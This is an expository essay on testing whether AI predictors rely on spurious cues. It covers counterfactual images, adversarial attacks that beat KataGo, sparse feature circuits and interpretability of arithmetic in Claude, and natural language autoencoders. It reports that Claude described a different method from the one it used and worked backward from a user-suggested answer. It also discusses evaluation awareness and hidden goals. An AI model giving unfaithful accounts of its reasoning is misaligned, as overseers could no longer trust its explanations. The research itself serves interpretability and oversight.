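A tester can have a program search for a change that alters a classifier's answer, instead of choosing which feature to change. The program produces a counterfactual image, which is a slightly altered version of a picture that the classifier labels differently. If a classifier labels a face as not smiling, the program searches for the most similar picture that the classifier would label as smiling. If the altered face has a different mouth, the classifier has probably learned something valid, but if the mouth is the same and a watermark is bolder, the classifier has probably learned to use the watermark as a cue.

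If the program could alter pixels freely, it would produce an adversarial example, which people can't interpret. It therefore passes its changes through a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, to keep the result looking like a photograph. Both follicle studies used a generator called the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, which also searches with a smoother copy of the classifier to avoid tiny adversarial changes. It alters only one feature in each picture and blocks changes it has already tried, so that the next picture shows something new.

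Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses these pictures to correct the classifier:

1. The program makes counterfactual versions of the training pictures.
2. A teacher compares each one with the original and decides whether the true class has changed.
3. If it hasn't, the program adds the altered picture to the training data with the original label.
4. The classifier trains again on the enlarged set, and the cycle can repeat.

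Suppose a picture shows a dark square on a bright background, and the program makes the classifier output "bright square" by darkening the background. The teacher sees that the square is still dark. The new training example is a dark square on a dark background, one of the rare combinations the classifier needs to learn from. CFKD can work even when the original data contain no such examples.

The teacher can be a person or a program with a map of where the valid feature is. In most of the experiments it was an "oracle", a second network trained on data without the misleading correlation. Bender and colleagues also tried a teacher that answered at random, which reduced the classifier to guessing. The improvement therefore comes from the accuracy of the teacher's answers and not just from the extra pictures. The choice of generator also matters. On the tissue pictures, the Smooth Counterfactual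 Explorer raised accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7%, while three older generators left it at 55.3% or lower.

### Corrections with eight examples

Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways to correct a network that already relies on a cue. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a small dataset in which every combination of class and cue is equally common. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations the network gets wrong most. P-ClArC estimates which pattern of internal activity represents the cue and removes that pattern. RR-ClArC uses the same pattern but retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

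They made the data scarce and skewed to resemble the data in medical work. Apart from the follicles, each set had 800 training and 200 validation pictures, and each rare combination appeared in only eight training and two validation pictures. The cue was skewed in both classes in the "symmetric" sets, as with the squares, and in only one class in the "asymmetric" sets. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, so that high accuracy on the common ones can't hide failures on the rare ones.

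| Task and cue | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares: background (symmetric) | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling: watermark (symmetric) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair: gender (symmetric) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour: hospital (symmetric) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
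| Tumour: hospital (asymmetric) | 75.4% | 81.8% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 75.1% | 75.4% |
| Follicles: size | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine sets. Some of this advantage may come from the set-up. The other methods received correct labels for the cue, but CFKD's oracle had learned the task itself from balanced data. A hospital with only eight rare examples would not have such data and would need a human expert in place of the oracle. DFR was also at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training pictures that the network usually classified perfectly already, which left it little to learn from. Bender helped develop CFKD, so this isn't an independent test. The researchers also corrected only one trained network per set.

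The shortage of rare examples makes the cue hard to detect. In practice nobody would have labels for it, so Delzer and Bender tried to produce them with SpRAy, the method that groups similar attribution maps. This worked well for the squares. For the unsmiling faces, SpRAy labelled 30 pictures as having a bold watermark, but only 20% of them had one. For blond hair it gave no usable labels and often grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender. They usually had to draw the groups by hand, and they already knew which cue they were looking for.

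The shortage also makes it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. With two validation pictures for a rare combination, one lucky answer raises the average over the four combinations by 12.5 percentage points. A network that classifies only 30% of such pictures correctly has a 9% chance of getting both right. If a team tried 20 such networks, and their successes were independent, there would be an 85% chance that at least one got both right. The methods with many settings to tune were affected most. On the follicles, the version of P-ClArC with the best validation score reached 76.6% in the final test, while a version the researchers had not chosen reached 81.1%. With SpRAy's labels for the same pictures, choosing a version of RR-ClArC by its validation score was little better than choosing at random.

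### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo is a program for Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. It learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how its network would respond to any position, but had no access to its parameters.

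The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead). It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another attacker with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The new attacker led KataGo to let a large ring of its own stones be captured. It won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move. Yet it loses to amateurs. Human experts have also learned the ring trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

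Unlike Hans, who couldn't calculate, KataGo is good at its task. It still loses to the attacks because they create positions that rarely arise in ordinary games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suggest that the program learned a way to judge which groups of stones are in danger that works almost everywhere but fails when a group forms a ring. In self-play, the opponent has the same fault, so it rarely takes advantage. This explanation is still a conjecture, but the researchers ruled out one alternative, that the fault comes from KataGo's type of network. They trained a program with a different type, and it also lost to ring attacks.

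The developer of KataGo responded by starting some of KataGo's training games from ring positions, and the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against it. They also tried their own defence, in which KataGo and an attacker took turns improving over nine rounds.

| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins |
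|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. But each version passed a test against the attacks used to train it and then failed against variations that a person would find no harder. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did poorly because it had become stuck on a poor strategy, so KataGo might have seemed safe. The last attacker in the series could beat those versions too.

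### From orbits to forces

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he knew that their orbits are ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ their masses, r the distance between them and G a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts orbits had also learned Newton's law. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

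The researchers then trained the same model further to predict the force on a planet. An orbit gives almost no information about the planet's mass, since a heavier planet would follow the same path. They therefore gave the model the force at two moments in each test system, so that only distance could change the answer. A model that had learned Newton's law would need to know only that doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

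The orbit model's force predictions were poor. A program that searched for the formula that best fitted them returned a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses and positions, the program found Newton's law every time. The differing formulas show that the orbit model had no single rule for force that it applied everywhere. They are probably not laws that the model follows, because a formula fitted to poor predictions will usually look odd.

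*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, attributes part of this failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 steps and given each step its own symbol, so the model had to learn which symbols were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal map. Liu and colleagues gave new models ordinary coordinates instead. Models that could use the last 100 positions represented the ellipse's dimensions almost perfectly, while models limited to the last two represented the force almost perfectly. The models with the longer history made better predictions.

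Fitting an ellipse is a legitimate way to predict orbits, since it works for any planet circling a star, but it doesn't provide the force. The almost perfect score and the failed test can therefore both be accurate measurements of one model, which had learned enough for the first task but not the second. However, Liu and colleagues' result comes from the models' internal activity, and doesn't establish that the models limited to two positions would use what they represent on a new task.

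### When passing a test is evidence

A correct prediction supports a claim about how a predictor works only if the predictor would probably have failed had the claim been false. Philosophers of science call this severe testing. In the weak version given in the post on Error Statistics, data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method had practically no chance of finding flaws in the claim. The network's 97.5% on the squares is therefore poor evidence that it had learned to use the square, because a network that used only the background would have scored about the same.

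The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his co-authors apply the requirement to the claim that image-recognition networks see the way people do. Much of the support for this claim comes from networks that predict people's responses or brain activity when they look at photographs. Bowers and his co-authors object that these studies seldom change one feature at a time, so a network could succeed by using features that accompany the ones people use.

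Several critics took this as a call to give up on networks as models of vision. Felix Wichmann and colleagues replied that nothing shows future networks can't pass the tests that current ones fail. Others argued that a serious model of vision must at least recognise photographs, which many older psychological models can't do. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues answer that they never recommended abandoning networks, and that recognising photographs makes a system resemble human vision but doesn't explain human vision. Wichmann and colleagues are right that a network with a different design or training might pass, but a failed test still counts against the tested network as a model of human vision.

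A later dispute concerned Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments. It did better than established psychological models in 159 of 160 experiments. In a comment on the Error Statistics post, Bowers reports that he and his colleagues then gave it a memory test in which people can repeat about seven digits, and Centaur could often repeat 256. *Nature* rejected their criticism, partly on the grounds that the model shouldn't be expected to match people in extreme situations. The result matters little if the claim is only that Centaur predicts behaviour in experiments like those in its training data, but it matters a great deal if the claim is that Centaur works like a human mind, since limited memory is one of the best-known facts about people.

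### Features nobody thought to change

A test that exposes one flaw can miss another. Swapping the hospitals' shares of tumours would expose a network that relies on the hospitals' colours, but not one that relies on a trace left by a microscope that both hospitals use. Testers can design edits only for features that someone has thought of. A network may therefore pass all of these tests, and change its answer when the valid feature changes, while still using an unreadable cue.

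Automatic searches partly overcome this limit. The attacker in Go built rings without being programmed to, and a counterfactual generator can alter a watermark without being programmed to look for one. But a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find, as the three unsuccessful attackers in Go showed. Counterfactual generators for images are also likely to miss unreadable features, because they are designed to avoid adversarial examples and so reject changes that people can't see.

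Someone also has to judge what the search finds. CFKD did not improve average accuracy on the asymmetric tissue pictures, and accuracy on the worst combination of class and cue fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender inspected the altered pictures but couldn't tell what had gone wrong, because they lacked the medical expertise to know what a correct one would look like.

A human teacher could make a worse mistake with a feature that no expert can read. If the generator changed such a feature, the teacher would see no relevant difference and keep the original label. That would be correct for a spurious cue, which the network could then unlearn without anyone having understood it. But if the feature were valid, keeping the label would train the network to ignore something that had made it accurate.

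## Examining the computation inside the model

Testing a predictor by changing its input requires an input on which a sound predictor and a flawed one would disagree, and sometimes nobody has one. If the only data are biographies of male professors and female nurses, for example, a classifier that uses profession and one that uses gender will agree on all of them. Someone who suspected gender could swap the pronouns, but someone who didn't would have no reason to try it.

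Samuel Marks, an AI safety researcher, calls such a pair behaviourally identical classifiers. Two classifiers f and g are behaviourally identical on a set of inputs D if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. They may still give different answers outside D, where people will use them. In the strict version of Marks's problem, researchers have no data from outside D and must work out which classifier uses the intended features. In an easier version, they also have inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, but they don't know the right answers for those inputs.

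The problem is most serious for tasks that people cannot check. Developers often train AI systems to give answers that human raters approve of. On easy questions, raters approve of the right answers, so a system that gives right answers behaves the same as one that gives whatever raters like. The two differ only on hard questions, where raters can't tell which answer is right. Marks proposes judging such systems by the computation behind their answers.

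### Removing the features that shouldn't matter

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried this on Pythia-70M, a small language model. Single units in such a model are hard to read, because superposition spreads each feature over many units. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that converts its input into another form and learns to rebuild the input from it. In a sparse autoencoder, the other form is a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero:

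x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here x is the list of activations at one place in the model. Each v is a fixed pattern of activity, and the f in front of it is the strength of that pattern for the current input. The term b is the same for every input, and ε is whatever the sum leaves out. Training makes ε small but also penalises the total of the strengths, so that a few patterns account for each input. Marks and colleagues allowed 64 times as many patterns as x has numbers. Ideally, each pattern corresponds to one feature of the text, such as a female pronoun.

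Suppose x is (3.1, 3.9) and the available patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two reproduce x exactly, with strengths of 3.1 and 3.9, which add up to 7. The third pattern alone, with a strength of 5, gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.02. If the penalty is more than 0.01 per unit of strength, training favours the single pattern.

Their method for correcting a classifier, called SHIFT, has four steps:

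1. Estimate how much each pattern affects the classifier's answers on the available data, and keep the patterns with the largest effects.
2. Read the texts in which each of these patterns is most active and the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant patterns to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier again on the same data.

The researchers trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this test set, a classifier that ignored gender would give answers matching the person's gender 50% of the time. Of the 67 patterns that most affected the trained classifier's answers, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.

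| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 patterns removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 patterns removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 single units removed, chosen using the balanced set | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The corrected classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although the correction used no biographies of female professors or male nurses. Removing single units worked much worse, even though the researchers chose them using the balanced data. They also tried to judge the units by reading them, as in step 2, but gave up because almost none were readable.

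The researchers did use some outside information, since they interpreted the patterns using a large collection of general text, which presumably mentions some male nurses. That text was probably not essential, because a pattern active only on "she" would look much the same in the original biographies. A bigger limitation is that gender is an easy cue to recognise, and the researchers had chosen it themselves.

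### Adding by going round a circle

Arithmetic, which Hans seemed to have mastered, suits this kind of inspection because people know several ways to do it. The best-understood case is a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 comes to 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and a full turn takes away 113.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

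By examining the network's parameters and activations, they found that it had learned to add by rotation:

1. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. It does this for five values of k, called frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A higher frequency takes each number further round the circle.
2. It combines the angles of a and b using school trigonometry: cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B. It never has to subtract 113, because a full turn leads back to the same point.
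3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(A + B − C), where C is the angle of c. This is 1 when c is right and lower otherwise.
4. It adds up the results for the five frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

The table works this out for 55 + 71, giving the frequencies equal weight for simplicity.

| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
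| 13 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

A single frequency would not be enough, because a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, the wrong answer 21 scores 0.998, and with k = 1, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998. Only the right answer scores high at all five frequencies.

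The interventions are the strongest evidence for this account. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its error much larger. Keeping only those five reduced the error by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise.

The same work shows how a network's method can change while its scores stay the same. From about 1,400 to 9,400 passes, the network's error barely changed on either the training sums or new ones, but deleting the five frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training sums. The network was switching from memorised answers to rotation, and both methods gave the same answers on those sums. Its accuracy on new sums rose only later, as weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, pushed training to remove what the network had memorised.

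*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that later researchers found other mechanisms for modular addition when they changed the training settings or the type of network. A high score on the task is therefore not evidence that a network uses rotation in particular.

A mechanism can also look unreadable because researchers analyse it with the wrong mathematics. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once, which suggested a messy method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they looked this way because they had been analysed with a tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication finds only a few prominent frequencies and shows that the network multiplies by adding exponents. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying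 directly gives the same answer, since 2 × 6 = 12 and 12 − 7 = 5. Before this analysis, the network's features could have passed for an example of the Actually Smart Hans Problem.

### Adding by several rough methods

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in a single step. To find which parts of a model were important, they ran it on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and saved its activations. They then copied one part's activations into the run on 226 − 68 and measured whether 158 became less likely and 38 more likely. When they replaced the activations of all other parts with averages, the parts they had identified accounted for 96% of the models' performance on these problems.

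In the later layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 units per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to do arithmetic. Many responded to simple numerical patterns. One was most active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made all the numbers in that range more likely. The model produces a correct answer such as 158 because many units each make it slightly more likely. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and conclude that the models neither follow one general procedure nor simply recall memorised sums.

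Work on Anthropic's Claude found something similar. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method that replaces parts of a model with more readable components trained to imitate them. The researchers then trace which patterns of activity contribute to which others, and to the answer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, summarise what this showed about how Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59. It uses three paths at the same time:

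- One estimates the size of the sum, at about 92.
- Another works out that the sum ends in 95.
- A third works out that the last digit is 5.

If the estimate is accurate to within 5, the answer must be between 87 and 97, and the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. If the estimate could be off by 10, both 85 and 95 would fit, and the path for the last two digits would determine which is correct.

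Unlike the questioner's head jerk, these paths all rely on arithmetic that holds regardless of who asks. For example, a sum of two numbers ending in 6 and 9 always ends in 5. The unit for answers from 150 to 180 is also valid, but it is useful only within that range, so the model needs many other units to cover the rest. Such a collection can be reliable for numbers of familiar size but fail on larger ones.

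*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, reports that when Claude was asked how it had reached 95, it described a different method, the one taught in schools, in which you add the ones and carry the 1. Claude probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, while training shaped its own method only through the answers, so the mismatch need not be deception. On a harder problem for which a user had suggested an answer, the researchers found that Claude settled on the number first and then produced steps that led to it.

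### Is this understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three kinds by what researchers can find inside a model:

- *Conceptual understanding* requires an internal pattern that connects many different descriptions of the same thing.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* requires links between such patterns that represent facts, and that can change when the facts do.
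- *Principled understanding* requires a compact mechanism that produces the right answers for a whole class of cases, in place of memorised examples.

A pattern must be active at the right times and also affect what the model does. Claude 3 Sonnet had a pattern that was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When Anthropic's researchers set the pattern's activity to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

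By these criteria, the small network has principled understanding of modular addition. It replaced thousands of memorised sums with one mechanism. That mechanism is based on facts of trigonometry and works for sums the network had never seen. Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding crystallised, because the mechanism stays fixed once training ends and can't adapt to a new kind of problem.

Sceptics hold that language models match statistical patterns in text without any grasp of what the text is about. David Leslie, for example, argues that these models join strings of symbols according to how often they occur together and lack the basic capacities for meaning. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) cites Leslie's statement of this view and rejects the view.

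The small network is a counterexample to the claim that networks only store examples or count which symbols appear together. But a sceptic could accept all of Nanda and colleagues' findings and still deny that the network understands numbers. To this network, 55 is just one of 113 symbols, and replacing the numbers with arbitrary names would not have changed the training. The network can't count out 55 wooden pins, as von Osten hoped Hans would. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that it has still grasped how the sums are connected, which is what they mean by principled understanding. The remaining disagreement is about whether understanding a number also requires connecting it to things in the world, and further inspection of this network would not settle that.

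Claude's method for 36 + 59 fits the criteria less well. The paths for the final digits apply a general rule, but the answer comes from several partial methods rather than a single principle. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, ranging from memorised text to real principles, which they think is a reason to trust the models less. People also use shortcuts, but they can set them aside and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases. A sceptic would take the mix as evidence that the models use clever tricks without understanding.

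Keller and Eisenmann make two replies to sceptics. They first argue that a simple training objective can produce complicated processing, much as the simple demands of survival and reproduction led to complicated social behaviour in animals. This is correct, but it shows only that understanding is possible, and the evidence on how language models add suggests a more mixed picture. They also argue that cognitive abilities come in degrees, so failing some tasks doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. This fits the evidence on arithmetic better, because Claude's method has more structure than a memorised table but less than the schoolbook procedure, which works for numbers of any length. Nikankin and colleagues also required an immediate answer in their experiments, so their results don't show what a model can do when it writes out its working.

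Even if researchers find the right mechanism, it may not determine the model's answer. Beckmann and Queloz cite work that found a circuit for the logical form of syllogisms in a language model. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises, because mechanisms that respond to content outweighed the one for logic. This is like the earlier cases in which a model could do a task but gave too much weight to a cue.

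### Labels that come from people

People have to name the patterns they find in a network, usually by looking for what the inputs that activate a pattern most have in common. They can then test the name by using it to predict which new inputs will activate the pattern. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this test can't distinguish a correct name from one that describes something correlated with what the pattern represents. Such an incorrect name may fail when the data change, and researchers who rely on it would be making the same mistake as a Clever Hans predictor.

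A search that starts from human concepts can also miss how a network organises its information. Researchers trained probes, which are classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to test whether a model trained on Othello moves represented the board. The probes had to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only weight the activations and add them up, had high error rates. More complicated probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but they are harder to interpret. A later team replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", and linear probes then worked almost perfectly. The model represented each disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent. Researchers found this because "mine" is a concept people already have, and they might never have thought to test for one that people lack.

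Nikankin and colleagues faced the same limitation. They based their list of heuristics on how units responded, and counted a unit as matching a heuristic if the overlap was above 60%. Of the most important units, 91% matched at least one heuristic. The other 9% could be doing something nobody recognised or could be noisy versions of the familiar types.

SHIFT depends on labels even more, because someone must use them to decide which patterns to remove. Marks expects this step to fail on harder problems. For example, one classifier might judge whether statements are true and another whether experts would believe them. Researchers would have to distinguish a pattern for "true" from one for "true according to experts", though both would be active on nearly all the same texts. Unreadable features pose the same risk here as in CFKD, because removing every pattern that nobody can interpret could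 remove valid features along with hidden cues.

### The part left over

Inspection also leaves some of the computation unexplained. In the autoencoders that Marks and colleagues used, the leftover term ε accounted for only 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, yet deleting it from the main stream of information between layers severely disrupted the model. SHIFT can't remove a cue stored in this leftover part, because the cue doesn't appear as a separate pattern that a person can inspect.

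Reading a model's computation can take a lot of work. When Marks and colleagues studied how Pythia-70M chooses between singular and plural verbs, they limited one analysis to 86 components so that they could label each by hand. These components accounted for about 21% of the model's performance on that task. Keller and Eisenmann write that tracing circuits in large models requires substantial manual labour and works only for some prompts.

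Replacing parts of a model with more readable ones brings back the original problem. Šekrst and Geld note that researchers judge the replacement by whether its outputs match the original model's. But two systems can produce the same outputs through different mechanisms, so the replacement could behave identically to the original while using different features.

Interventions on the original model reduce this risk. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The traced circuit suggested that the model first identified Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the pattern for Texas with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". If the proposed explanation had been wrong, this change would probably not have had the predicted effect.

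### Descriptions in plain English

Labelling patterns by hand is slow, so in 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed natural language autoencoders, which use English sentences instead of a list of pattern strengths. In the method, which Šekrst and Geld explain and then criticise, one copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives a list of activations, h, where a word would normally go, and writes a short description. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction, ĥ, close to h.

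The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between the original activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average. The scores for three Claude models were about 0.6 to 0.8.

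The verbaliser could meet this objective just as well with a private code that people can't read. The developers therefore first trained it on summaries Claude had written of the text before each activation, and penalised it for drifting from that style.

The main evidence for the method is what researchers have found with it. When Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description indicated that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse", turned both descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time. In another case, descriptions suggested that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English speaker as Russian. This led the developers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.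 The method also helped an automated auditor find the cause of a deliberately planted fault without the training data that auditors using earlier tools had needed.

Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that the description identifies the right activations, not that it interprets them correctly. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words on which the state is active, such as "sorry", and then interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list. Changing the interpretation to an estimate of the reader's social class would affect the score only insofar as the new words changed the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld compare a successful reconstruction to Hans's correct answers, which didn't show how he had produced them.

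The developers' tests partly support this objection. They deleted single claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, so accuracy does help the reconstruction. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more damage than deleting an unrelated one, which suggests that a false claim can also help if its subject is related. The proportion of invented claims also stayed about the same throughout training. All the deleted claims were about the text the model had read, so the tests don't show whether claims about its reasoning are accurate.

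The objection does not show that the descriptions are usually wrong, and the developers recommend treating them as hypotheses to check by other means. The conclusion about "rabbit" is safe because the researchers tested it with an intervention. Evaluation awareness is harder to check. When the developers made test prompts more realistic, among other changes, the awareness reported in the descriptions changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that this shows something in the model distinguishes tests from real use, but that it could be a response to artificial wording rather than a belief about being tested.

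They argue that safety researchers lack independent checks in the cases where they most need them, such as hidden goals. This is slightly overstated, since their own proposal would provide a partial check. Researchers could edit the claim about the model's reasoning, convert the edit into a change in activations, and test whether the model's behavior changes to match the new claim. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, researchers should treat the claim as unverified.

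The method is poorly suited to unreadable features, because the verbaliser has to write in English and learned its style from summaries of ordinary text. If the model used a property that English has no word for, that property might be lost in the 20% to 40% of the variation that the reconstruction misses. The verbaliser might also describe the property in familiar words that happened to lead the reconstructor to the right activations. The description would then score well, and a reader would have no reason to suspect it was wrong.

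## Turning a model's features into concepts people can use

When a feature has no name in English, researchers can try to teach people to recognize it. They find the feature inside the predictor, pick out examples that show it clearly, and train someone on them. If that person then does better on new cases, the feature contained usable information and the person has learned to recognize it.

Teaching is therefore both a remedy for the Actually Smart Hans Problem and a test of whether a particular feature is beyond people. But people can learn a cue as easily as a valid feature. A radiologist taught to recognise Mount Sinai's equipment would have got better at predicting pneumonia labels in the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images, but no better in Indiana. People may also fail to learn a feature that is within their reach because the examples were badly chosen.

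### New ideas from a chess program

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and plays far better than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside it for ideas that strong players lacked and tried to teach those ideas to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero chooses a move by trying out sequences of moves and using a network to judge the positions they lead to. The researchers compared the sequence it preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. They looked for a vector v, a list with one number for each unit in a layer of the network, that satisfies

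v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

for every step t. Here z⁺ₜ is the list of the units' activations after t moves of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected one. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If the activations were (2, 5, 1) for the preferred sequence and (2, 3, 4) for the rejected one, the vector (0, 1, 0) would score them 5 and 3. The researchers penalised the total size of the entries, so most of them ended up as zero and each candidate concept depended on few units.

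Many such vectors separate good moves from bad ones in only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether another program could learn the concept each vector represented. For each vector, they collected positions in which it scored highly. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's moves in those positions, and trained it on some of them. They kept the concept only if the earlier version then chose the finished program's moves more often in positions it had not trained on. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.

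The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on positions from human games and from AlphaZero's own games. They then tried to rebuild each vector from the main patterns in each set, and dropped any vector that the human patterns rebuilt at least as well as AlphaZero's. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

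*Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero* (2025), which reproduces the summary of the study's journal version, calls the result "machine-unique knowledge". The filter supports the weaker claim that a pattern is poorly represented in human games as AlphaZero's network encodes them. A grandmaster might still know the idea but rarely get the chance to play it.

The grandmasters first worked without help on puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves, and finally worked on new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

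| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the tests were small. The percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the fourth gained only one puzzle. Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24. The study compares the same players before and after, so some of the gain could come from practice with AlphaZero's general style rather than from the particular concepts. The grandmasters also failed to learn one of the concepts, and the result doesn't show whether that concept is too strange for people or just needed more examples.

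It is also hard to tell what the grandmasters learned. They were given examples but no definition, so a player might find the right move more often and still be unable to say what the positions have in common. Under Boge's modest definition of a concept, this could count as having one, provided the player can combine the new idea with others. But a player who can't state the idea will find it harder to pass on.

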